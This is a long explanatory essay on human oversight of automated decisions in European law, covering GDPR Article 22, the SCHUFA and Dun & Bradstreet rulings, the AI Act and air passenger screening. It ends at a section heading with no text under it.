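# Human oversight in European AI law, and why a human reviewer is not enough without governance

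## What human oversight means and how it entered European law

Human oversight of an automated system means that people monitor it, judge its outputs and can override or stop it. European law has required human involvement in certain automated decisions since 1995. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) notes that the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires oversight of every system it classes as high-risk, including systems for credit scoring, hiring, education, medicine and public administration.

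A loan officer at a bank might open an application and find that the scoring software has already marked it "reject". The company that developed and sold the software is the provider. The bank, which uses it under its own authority, is the deployer. If the bank has assigned the officer to check the software's outputs, the officer is the overseer. The applicant is the affected person. The officer may have information that the software lacks, for instance that the applicant has just started a better-paid job. But the officer may have four minutes per file, no explanation of the score, and a manager who questions every departure from it.

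The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, calls human involvement "effective" only when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, such as preventing harm or making decisions fairer (*TechDispatch #2/2025*, 2025). To meet that standard, a bank would have to know whether an officer's involvement improved its decisions. Proof that the officer looked at the screen would not be enough.

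### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers describe the officer's position as "human in the loop" or "human on the loop", often loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define a human in the loop as someone whose contribution the process needs to produce any decision. A human on the loop is outside a process that produces decisions by default, but can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux compare the human in the loop to a gate and the human on the loop to a switch.

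When a loan officer is in the loop, applications wait while the officer is at lunch, but when the officer is on the loop, rejection letters keep going out. A scale of automation levels from 2000, which Baum and Laux discuss, places these two arrangements next to each other. At level five, the computer acts if the person approves, so an officer who does nothing blocks the decision. At level six, the computer gives the person a limited time to veto and then acts, so doing nothing lets the decision through.

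People on the loop can also act at different times. An officer might monitor rejections just before they go out and stop a doubtful one. A review team might read a month of decisions and adjust the software, which helps future applicants but doesn't change past decisions. Or the bank might set limits beforehand, such as barring the software from rejecting any existing customer without a person's approval.

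An officer who must click "confirm" on every rejection is in the loop, but oversees nothing if they click without reading. Baum and Laux therefore argue that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect applicants better than a compulsory click. They also concede that monitoring is hard, because a person who only monitors gets less practice than one who decides, and has to stay alert without being engaged in the work. In many workplaces, the same person does both jobs. The bank asks the officer who has to clear the queue to question the software as well, and the two tasks conflict.

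Either arrangement can work badly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, or algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's output even when following it would give better results. The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is not enough on its own to show which is present, because a rate near zero could mean that the software is excellent or that the reviewer is not paying attention.

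### One case or the whole system

Human intervention means that one person changes the outcome of one case, as when a loan officer reverses a rejection. In institutional oversight, an organisation or public body decides whether a system may be used at all, tests how people and software perform together, and corrects or withdraws the system if they perform badly.

Suppose the bank's software consistently undercounts the income of self-employed applicants. Each officer sees a few such files a week, and each looks like an ordinary borderline case. The pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of decisions with what the applicants really earned. An alert officer can correct the decision for one applicant, but only the bank or the provider can fix how the software scores them all. Individual review is still necessary, because the bank's statistics may look excellent even when a clerk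 mistypes a salary and one applicant loses a loan as a result. That applicant needs a person to look at the file.

For this reason, Baum and Laux propose layers of oversight in which one person monitors individual decisions, another reviews patterns across many decisions, and a third checks compliance with the law. People in the higher layers can have the distance from daily work that a front-line officer lacks, but they also need the power to act. In 2020, for example, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British school exam grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied.

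### Why lawmakers want a human

The most familiar reason for human oversight is to correct errors. Software encounters situations its designers did not foresee, and a person may notice when this happens. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that receives income records contradicting what the claimant declared. The EDPS thinks the software should alert an official and, if necessary, hand over the case.

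Dignity is a separate reason for human oversight that does not depend on people being more accurate than machines. Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, accept that machines can in principle decide faster, more accurately and more fairly than people, and note that this is in tension with the approach of EU data protection law. On the dignity view, a refusal can wrong an applicant even when it is correct, if no person considered the applicant's situation. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, even suggested that the insult of being judged by a machine might, in some circumstances, count as a significant effect in law.

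Lawmakers also want accountability, meaning that someone answers for the decision. But the EDPS warns that adding a human should not become a way to deflect accountability for what the system does. For example, a bank could blame the loan officer for confirming a bad score without fixing the score.

Finally, contestability is the affected person's ability to challenge a decision. To do this, the applicant needs to know roughly why the bank refused and to reach someone who will listen and can change the result.

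These aims can call for different arrangements. A bank that cared only about errors would send officers the files they assess better than the software, and might keep them away from the rest. To protect dignity, it would have a person review every refusal, including the obvious ones. For contestability, it would need a person only when an applicant complains, preferably not the officer who confirmed the refusal. Accountability depends less on who reads the file than on who has authority over the system. A rule that requires only that a human be involved therefore leaves open which of these problems the human is there to solve, and the European rules have differed on this.

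### From the French law of 1978 to the 1995 Directive

The European rule began with a scandal over SAFARI, a French government project that would have used the social security number as a single identifier across all public files. When the French press revealed the project in 1974, people feared that it would let the state organise a "hunt for the French", according to the *Premier rapport au Président de la République et au Parlement* (1980) of CNIL, the French data protection authority. The government temporarily barred its departments from linking files without the prime minister's permission and appointed a commission, whose 1975 report led to the law of 6 January 1978.

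Article 2 of that law barred courts from basing any decision that assessed a person's behaviour on an automated profile, even in part. Administrative and private decisions, such as a bank's, could use a profile as long as it was not the *sole* basis. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning in automated processing whose results were used against them. Later European law did not keep Article 2's distinction, but France has kept the stricter rule for courts. *Amendement no CL104* (Forteza, 2018) restated that rule when parliament revised the law, and the deputies adopted the text.

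The 1975 report also proposed an independent body to investigate, advise and check, and to help other state bodies use their own powers. This body became CNIL. From the start, France therefore limited what a machine could decide in an individual case and gave a permanent authority the job of overseeing automated systems.

Hardly any other country copied Article 2 before the EU took it up; Bygrave counts only Spain and Portugal. In 1990 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed a similar rule for all member states. It argued that people lose the capacity to influence decisions about them if institutions decide solely on the basis of a person's "data shadow". In 1992 it added that human decision-makers may give too much weight to the computer's result, which has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and so abdicate responsibility. This is a fair description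 of automation bias, yet the Commission used it to justify a rule that relied on human judgement as the remedy.

Article 15 of the Data Protection Directive, adopted in 1995, gave every person a right not to be subject to certain decisions. Bygrave breaks the provision into four conditions, all of which had to hold:

- someone, or something, makes a decision about a person;
- the decision has legal effects or significantly affects that person;
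- it rests solely on automated processing of data;
- the data serve to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct.

The right applied only if every condition was met, and Bygrave compared it to a house of cards. Its scope depended largely on the word "solely". Under a strict reading, the article would never apply, because people write all software and so no decision is wholly automatic. Bygrave proposed a practical reading in which a decision is solely automated if no person actively assesses the computer's result before it becomes final, even when the decision carries someone's name. Under that reading, a decision is still solely automated when the loan officer confirms it without looking.

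The Directive allowed automated decisions in the course of making a contract, including a loan, if the applicant got what they asked for or if suitable safeguards existed, such as a chance to put their point of view. The Commission had explained in 1992 that a bank could approve a loan using software alone, but that after a negative score it might, for example, defer its answer until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. Bygrave thought it was a mistake to treat approvals so leniently, because an applicant may gladly accept a loan without learning that a fuller look at their circumstances would have produced a larger one on better terms.

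The right was also weak once someone used it. According to Bygrave, an organisation facing a successful objection had to critically review the criteria behind its decision, but did not have to change them. Other parts of the Directive provided for institutional oversight by requiring prior checks on especially risky data processing and giving independent authorities the power to ban processing. But the Directive did not connect these measures to the human reviewer, and Article 15 did not require a bank or an authority to find out whether its reviewers ever changed a result.

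The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the Directive in 2018 and kept the rule in Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*.

### From ethical guideline to proposed law

Data protection law covered automated decisions because they used personal data. The next step came from AI ethics. In June 2018 the Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and asked it for ethics guidelines and policy recommendations (Smuha, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). The group published a draft in December 2018 and delivered a revised text in March 2019 (European Commission, *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168*, 2019).

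The guidelines set seven requirements for trustworthy AI, the first of which was human agency and oversight. ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines* summarises the three approaches to oversight they offered: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its wider effects on society, and decides whether and when to use it. This approach is the closest of the three to institutional oversight. The guidelines were not binding. The European Commission collected feedback from organisations that tried them, and in July 2020 the group issued a final checklist that developers and deployers could use to assess themselves.

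By then the Commission had already moved towards compulsion. In its White Paper on AI of 2020, the European Commission listed human oversight among the mandatory requirements that a future law could impose on high-risk applications, alongside rules on training data, record-keeping, information, and accuracy. It gave four examples of what oversight might look like:

- a person reviews and validates the output before it takes effect, as when only a human may reject an application for social security benefits;
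- the output takes effect at once but a person can review it afterwards, as with a rejected credit card application;
- a person monitors the system while it runs and can stop it, as with a stop button in a driverless car;
- designers build in limits, so that the car stops operating when poor visibility makes its sensors unreliable.

An applicant for benefits gets a human review before a refusal, while an applicant for a credit card gets one only afterwards. The Commission said that the type and degree of oversight should depend on the system's intended use and its effects on people. That principle is sensible but hard to apply to a mortgage. All four of the Commission's examples specify when human control applies, but not what the reviewer must know, how much time the reviewer has, or who finds out whether the reviews catch anything.

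The White Paper also proposed placing each duty on whoever could best deal with the risk, so developers would answer for development and deployers for use. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, kept that division, and its Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. These duties were postponed in 2026 and, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

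### The instruments side by side

EU law now contains several human-involvement rules, written for different sectors.

| Instrument | Adopted | Who must act | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Protection Directive, Article 15 | 1995 (replaced in 2018) | Organisations deciding about people, under national law | Take a real part in significant decisions that evaluate a person, unless an exception applies |
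| GDPR, Article 22 | 2016 | Organisations that control personal data | Take a real part in significant decisions; where a contract or consent permits full automation, intervene on request |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | 2016 | Police and other criminal justice authorities | Intervene on request where a law permits a solely automated decision with serious adverse effects |
| Passenger data directive, Article 6(5) | 2016 | National units that screen air passengers | Review every automated match individually |
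| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | 2022 | Online platforms | Supervise decisions on users' complaints |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | 2024 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Monitor the system, interpret its output, and override or stop it where needed |
| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | 2024 | Digital labour platforms | Decide on suspending or closing a worker's account; review decisions that workers challenge |

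The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, shows how limited the human role can be. Article 20 requires online platforms, except the smallest, to run a free complaints system for users whose posts they remove or whose accounts they suspend. Under Article 20(6), platforms must decide those complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. Software may take the original decision alone, so if the user doesn't complain, a human may never review the case.

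The wording on complaints mixes the two positions described above. "Supervision" suggests staff on the loop, who watch over a stream of decisions and correct some of them, while "not solely" suggests a person with a part in each one. This leaves unclear whether a platform could let software draft every answer and have staff approve them in batches. The article does at least mention the reviewer's qualifications, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR.

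## The right to human intervention in the GDPR and the SCHUFA credit score case

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, treated this as a prohibition, although the wording suggests a right that someone has to claim. An organisation that takes such a decision without meeting one of the exceptions therefore breaks the law even if nobody objects. Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. It was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

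### When Article 22 applies

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. Unlike the 1995 Directive, it does not require that the data be used to evaluate the person. It mentions such evaluation, which the GDPR calls profiling, only as one form of automated processing.

The GDPR does not define "decision". The CJEU reads the word broadly, partly because recital 71, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, says that a decision "may include a measure". The recital's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

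A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or duties, for example by ending a contract or refusing a benefit that the law provides. Nobody has a legal right to a bank loan, so a refusal usually falls under "similarly significant" effects. The sums can be small, and Austrian courts have applied the rules on automated decisions to the refusal of a €10-a-month mobile phone contract.

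Article 22 allows a solely automated decision in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards, and the CJEU held in SCHUFA that they must include the same three rights. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

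A bank can therefore involve a loan officer at two points. If the officer takes a real part before the bank refuses an application, the decision is not solely automated and the prohibition does not apply. If the software refuses the application alone under one of the exceptions, an officer must step in afterwards if the applicant asks. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that a person must also handle the applicant's challenge, since it would make no sense for another automated decision to settle it.

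### Why a token reviewer does not count

The prohibition would be easy to avoid if any human involvement were enough. The EU's data protection authorities therefore set a higher standard in joint guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. The guidelines warn organisations against "fabricating human involvement" and require oversight to be more than "a token gesture", according to *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and has to consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the software's result without any real influence on it does not meet this standard.

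Authority and competence are separate requirements. A senior manager who can reverse a refusal but doesn't know what the score measures would not meet the test, and neither would an experienced credit analyst who can see that the score is wrong but needs permission to depart from it. The GDPR also makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply, so a bank should be able to show what its reviewers do. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court used this kind of test against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

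The test is still easy to meet. Levitina points out that the GDPR sets no quality requirements for the human part of a decision, and that applicants have to accept whichever reviewer the organisation provides. A reviewer can have full authority and adequate training and still be biased or trust the software too much. The AI Act sets a separate, more detailed standard for overseers. According to Baum and Laux, its purpose is also different, because lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a person within the decision process, while the AI Act requires someone who can correct that process.

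### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a private company that supplies banks and other businesses with information about people's creditworthiness. It calculates a score for the probability that a person will, for example, repay a loan. It assigns the person to a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that they will behave like the others in that group.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in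 October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22.

In December 2023 the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on that score. SCHUFA had argued, plausibly, that its score was only preparation and that the lender's refusal of a loan was the decision. The CJEU found that all three conditions were met. The word "decision" was broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation. SCHUFA produced that result automatically, and everyone agreed that this was profiling. The effect on applicants was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

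The narrower reading would have left a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation, because calculating the score would not have counted as a decision. The bank might have owed her an explanation, but a bank generally doesn't know how the agency arrived at the score. Companies could have avoided Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another issue the refusal.

Under the ruling, Article 22 can apply to a credit score even when a loan officer has to approve every refusal, if the officer almost always follows the score. Whether it applies depends on how much the score influences decisions in practice, so the bank's override rate is relevant evidence.

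This is difficult for the agency because the legal status of its score depends on how its customers use it. Suppose two banks buy the same score. One refuses everybody below a cut-off, while officers at the other read payslips and lend to a third of the people below it. On the CJEU's reasoning, the score is a decision about the first bank's applicants but perhaps not about the second's. The Court relied on the finding about "almost all cases" and did not set a minimum, so it is unclear how often staff must depart from a score before the score stops being decisive.

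It is also unclear how much a reviewer at the agency could do for someone like OQ. The reviewer could correct her data and recalculate the score, but could not make the bank lend her money.

Since the ruling, an agency whose scores have this effect must rely on one of the three exceptions. German law has a provision on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted it was sufficient because it regulated the use of scores and not their calculation. The CJEU added that a national law authorising such decisions must require appropriate statistical methods and measures to correct inaccurate data, reduce errors and prevent discrimination. These safeguards apply to the scoring system as a whole, so they could help people who never ask for a review.

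### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: the explanation owed to the person

An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know what led to it. The CJEU addressed this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10 phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, which Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to request. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order in court, citing trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019.

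CK still did not get an explanation. The agency had told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It had also given her a score that showed very good credit standing, although the operator had turned her down as a bad risk. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the agency had done enough, even though it had supplied nothing new since the ruling. CK challenged that decision in the Vienna administrative court, which appointed an expert to say what a proper answer would contain. The expert listed:

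- the personal data that went into each factor;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value the agency had assigned to CK for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

To let CK check that this information was accurate, the expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores it had produced with the same calculation rule in the six months before and after hers.

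The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The organisation has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It cannot use the system's complexity as an excuse. Sending a formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. For instance, an agency might say she would have passed if she had lived at the same address for two more years.

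An organisation that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

This right makes it more realistic to contest a decision, but CK could receive a clear and truthful explanation and still not know whether the method was fair to people like her. To find out, she would need to compare her result with others, which the expert's list of scores would have partly allowed. Under the ruling, an authority or court may examine that list even if CK is not allowed to see it.

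CJEU rulings bind national courts dealing with the same question, so both judgments are settled law in late 2026. Authorities are still working out the details, and the Dutch data protection authority has drafted guidelines that distinguish general explanations of a decision process from specific ones, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*.

### The Dutch authority's tool for meaningful intervention

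The Dutch authority has also tried to turn the test of meaningful involvement into questions that organisations can ask about their own staff. It published a consultation draft in March 2025 and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the final version on 23 July 2025. Both versions cover people, technology and design, process, and governance.

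On people, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asked in its draft whether reviewers have information that the algorithm lacks, and whether they could make the decision without the algorithm. In one of its examples, an algorithm flags an employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, but a reviewer might quickly notice that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day. In another, a misplaced comma makes an amount look so high that software signals fraud, while a person would recognise a typing error. Individual review can catch these errors because they are visible in the file and need only common sense to correct.

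Other examples concern the organisation around the reviewer. A manager sees at once that the system has linked an underperformance alert to the wrong employee, but nobody has shown the manager how to change the record. A company that assesses insurance claims tells its reviewers not to decide in favour of policyholders too often. The reviewers in both cases may be competent, and more training in statistics would not help them.

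In the draft, the authority also suggested ways to keep reviewers from relying too much on the algorithm. A reviewer could decide some cases before seeing the algorithm's result, so that the organisation can compare the two. The organisation could add randomly chosen people to the group that the algorithm selected for checks, so that reviewers cannot assume everyone in it is suspicious. Reviewers should have enough time, but the authority did not specify how much because it depends on the decision. They should also be able to overrule the algorithm without fear of punishment for a mistake. Where no single person understands both the subject and the software, the authority suggested using a team.

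According to Digital Policy Alert, the final version of the tool calls for continuing monitoring, including of override rates. This brings it close to institutional oversight, since someone has to review many decisions together. The tool is still guidance, which the authority presents as practical help, and the draft said it was not a checklist. The authority wrote it mainly for reviewers who act before a decision, but considers the same points relevant when someone requests intervention afterwards. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), which announced the final version, notes that the tool does not settle when an outcome counts as a "decision" or when it affects someone significantly.

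### A broader right for borrowers

Article 18 of Directive (EU) 2023/2225, the EU's revised consumer credit law, gives borrowers rights whenever a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if the decision is not based "solely" on that processing. A consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, state their own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. A lender therefore cannot refuse a review on the ground that a loan officer has already read the file.

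The Directive also deals with two practical problems in the SCHUFA case. Consumers request a human assessment from the lender, and the lender can change the outcome. If the lender refuses an application after an automated assessment, it must tell the consumer about the automated processing, the right to a human assessment and how to contest the refusal.

The right is limited to consumer credit. The Directive generally covers loans of up to €100,000 and excludes mortgages. An ordinary phone subscription like CK's does not count as credit. Member states had to pass national laws implementing the Directive by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. As of early December 2026, the right is too new for there to be evidence on how lenders handle requests or how often a review changes the result.

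### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

While consumer credit law was extending human review, the European Commission proposed to loosen the GDPR's general rule. Its Digital Omnibus proposal of 19 November 2025, which the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* summarises, would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. This proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed parts of the AI Act.

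The Commission's proposal would mainly change Article 22's contract exception. At present, the exception covers a solely automated decision only if it is "necessary" for a contract, and the authorities' guidelines interpret this strictly. If a bank could reasonably have an officer decide, full automation may not be necessary. Under the proposal, the exception could apply even where a human could make the decision. The applicant would keep the right to human intervention afterwards.

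A reasonable argument for the change is that a person could in principle take almost any lending decision, so reading the exception very strictly would leave it with almost no use. Online lenders also cannot easily tell when the exception applies. But the change would make it easier for a bank to remove the officer who now reads applications before they are refused, and to rely on applicants to complain instead. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of European digital rights organisations, calls the proposal an attempt to weaken one of the GDPR's key safeguards.

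Member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, appear to have had doubts too. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found in March that an early Council compromise had dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council revised its text again before agreeing its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that negotiations between the institutions could begin only once the European Parliament had agreed its own position. The proposal is therefore not law, and the existing Article 22 still applies.

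### One case at a time

Article 22 protects people case by case, even when the reviewer is competent and the explanation is clear. Suppose a lender's software undercounts self-employed income, as in the earlier example, and the lender, relying on the contract exception, wrongly refuses 200 self-employed applicants in a year. Ten of them ask for human intervention, and a careful officer reverses all ten refusals. The lender has respected the rights of everyone who asked, but the other 190 still have no loan. Article 22 does not require the officer to report the ten similar mistakes, or the lender to look for more.

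The remedy can also come very late. More than five years passed between OQ's complaint and the CJEU's ruling. CK's dispute was over a €10 phone contract. She won her case in 2019, but in 2025 the courts were still determining what the agency had to tell her, and few people would persist that long over such a small sum.

Others never learn that they have something to contest. Levitina warns that an organisation may add a human reviewer, conclude that Article 22 no longer applies, and tell the applicant nothing about the software. If the reviewer merely clicks "confirm", the applicant is entitled to an explanation but has no easy way to find this out.

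Defenders of the GDPR can reply that Article 22 is only one part of it. The right of access lets people see the data and scores an organisation holds about them, and if many people compared what they received, they might find a pattern. Article 35 requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks and safeguards, before it begins high-risk processing. This duty can apply even when a human takes the final decision. An assessment can examine the effect on self-employed applicants as a group before the lender refuses any of them.

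Regulators have applied the GDPR to automated systems as well as to individual decisions. In October 2024, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that impact assessments must fully cover compliance with Article 22, and that organisations using automated risk selection must investigate the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically. The authority did not need to wait for a taxpayer to complain about a particular decision before it urged the Dutch tax administration, in the August 2025 letter *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), to plan how it would test its automated selection tools against Article 22 and other rules.

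The reply is therefore partly right, but these measures also have weaknesses. Levitina questions whether information about one decision helps a person judge if it was fair, and argues that impact assessments should examine the reviewers' competence and performance as well as the software. Organisations carry out the assessments themselves and do not have to publish them. They have to consult the authority beforehand only if they expect a high risk to remain despite their safeguards. The GDPR also does not expressly require them to use the results of individual reviews in the assessment, so a lender could correct the same mistake many times without reconsidering its software. Monitoring override rates, as the Dutch tool recommends, would help the lender notice repeated mistakes.

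## Air passenger screening: human review of every automated match

*Directive (EU) 2016/681 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the PNR Directive, requires a person to review every match that air passenger screening software finds before the police receive it. A passenger name record, or PNR, is the file an airline creates when someone books a flight. It can include the itinerary, contact details, means of payment, seat number and baggage.

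Each member state has a passenger information unit, which belongs to the interior ministry, the border guard or a security agency, depending on the country. Airlines send it these records for everyone flying between the EU and other countries, and governments may add flights within the EU. The unit may use the data only against terrorism and serious crime. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), which reviewed the Directive's first two years, the records arrive 24 to 48 hours before departure. The unit therefore has some time to examine a match before the passenger lands.

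### From a booking to a police check

The software compares each record with databases of wanted people and objects. In one case the Commission describes, such a match allowed police to arrest a fugitive with a six-year sentence for drug offences as soon as the plane landed.

The software also compares records with preset criteria, which Verfassungsblog (2023) describes as algorithms that pick out passengers who fit an abstract profile. The criteria are meant to find people the police do not yet know. National authorities told the Commission that their criteria include booking through a travel agency that traffickers use, taking a longer and more expensive route than a tourist would choose, or carrying luggage that does not suit the length of the stay. One unit wrote criteria after the arrest of several drug smugglers, and they led to a previously unknown passenger carrying 4 kg of heroin.

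Both comparisons produce mistakes. A passenger may have the same name as someone in a database, and a family may have an innocent reason for an odd route. The data are also unreliable, since passengers supply them and airlines do not verify them.

Article 6(5) of the Directive therefore requires the unit to review each match individually "by non-automated means" and decide whether the police or another authority needs to act. Under Article 6(6), the unit may pass on a passenger's data only after that review and case by case. Article 7(6) then bars the authority that receives the data from relying solely on the automated processing to make a decision that seriously affects the passenger. A reviewer in the unit and an official outside it must both consider a match before it can lead to such a decision.

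### The Belgian challenge and the five-in-six figure

Belgium adopted its passenger data law in December 2016. In July 2017 the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights association, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul it. *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation* explains that Belgian law allows associations to challenge legislation directly, without an affected individual. This was useful because passengers may never find out about a match that a reviewer has discarded.

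The Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered them in *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), known as *Ligue des droits humains*. According to Kuskonmaz (2026), the case was the first of several legal challenges to the Directive. The Court of Justice described the system as "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance of everyone who flies, but upheld the Directive on condition that member states interpret it narrowly.

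The Court also noted how often the software was wrong. In 2018 and 2019, it said, individual review showed that at least five out of six of the people identified were false matches. The figure came from the Commission's review, which gives the underlying percentages:

| Year | Passengers the software flagged | Passengers still flagged after human review | Share of matches discarded (calculated) |
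|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.25% | 0.04% | about 84% |
| 2019 | 0.59% | 0.11% | about 81% |

Five in six is 83 per cent, so the Court's "at least" is slightly too strong for 2019, but its point still holds. At the 2019 rates, the software would flag 5,900 of every million passengers. Reviewers would discard 4,800 of these matches and pass 1,100 to the authorities. The share of passengers flagged also more than doubled in a year, so reviewers would have had more work even if passenger numbers had stayed the same.

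### Why most matches are false

Even good software can produce a high share of false matches. Suppose 10 of 100,000 passengers are real targets, and the software detects 90 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags only 0.05 per cent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Other passengers | about 50 | about 99,940 | 99,990 |
| Total | about 59 | about 99,941 | 100,000 |

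The software correctly clears about 99.95 per cent of innocent passengers, yet about 50 of its 59 matches are false. Innocent passengers outnumber targets by almost 10,000 to one, so even a 0.05 per cent error rate produces more false matches than there are targets. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

If engineers halved the false alarm rate, there would still be 25 false matches for every 9 true ones. If there were 100 targets on board instead of 10, the unchanged software would produce 90 true matches and 50 false ones, and would look much better. Terrorists are rare among air passengers, so a system that looks for them will produce mostly false matches unless it is almost perfect.

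The example is generous because it flags only about 0.06 per cent of passengers, a tenth of the share that the real systems flagged in 2019. The real detection rate is unknown, because nobody can count the targets who flew unnoticed.

### What the reviewers can and cannot correct

Suppose the reviewers in the example discard 45 of the 50 false matches and, by mistake, one of the 9 true ones. They pass on 13 people, of whom 8 are real targets. The review raises the share of targets from 15 to 62 per cent. The police have far fewer people to examine, and 45 innocent passengers avoid further checks.

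But reviewers see only the software's matches, so they never see the tenth target, whom it missed. They can reject false matches but cannot add missing ones, so their review cannot increase the number of targets found. In this example, it reduces that number from 9 to 8.

If the screening misses someone, the police can later ask the unit for that passenger's data. The Court required new circumstances to justify such a request, and normally prior approval from a court or an independent authority. The new information would have to come from elsewhere, such as an arrest or a witness.

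The real reviewers discarded more than 80 per cent of the software's matches, whereas override rates in some other public services are very low. This is probably because many of the errors were easy to check. If a passenger shares a name with a wanted person, a date of birth may show whether they are the same person. The reviewers' main task was also to test matches, whereas the loan officer's was to clear a queue.

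Still, the figures cover only what reviewers decided, not how many discarded matches were real targets or how many of the people passed on had done nothing wrong. A high override rate is good evidence that reviewers were not simply confirming the output, but weak evidence that their decisions were correct.

EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* argued that the same error rate should itself be ample evidence that automated screening is unsuitable for preventing terrorism and serious crime. The base-rate example weakens that argument, since a first check whose matches are mostly wrong can still be useful if the second check is quick and accurate. But a false match does harm even if it is discarded, because an official has read a traveller's booking details without good reason. The Commission itself regards a false match as a greater intrusion than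 storing the record.

The CJEU accepted that false matches and missed targets limited the system's usefulness, but it did not find the system unsuitable, because the screening had already identified passengers who posed a risk. However, it held that the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning of the subsequent verification". The legal case for the screening therefore becomes much weaker if the human review does not work.

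### Rules for the reviewers

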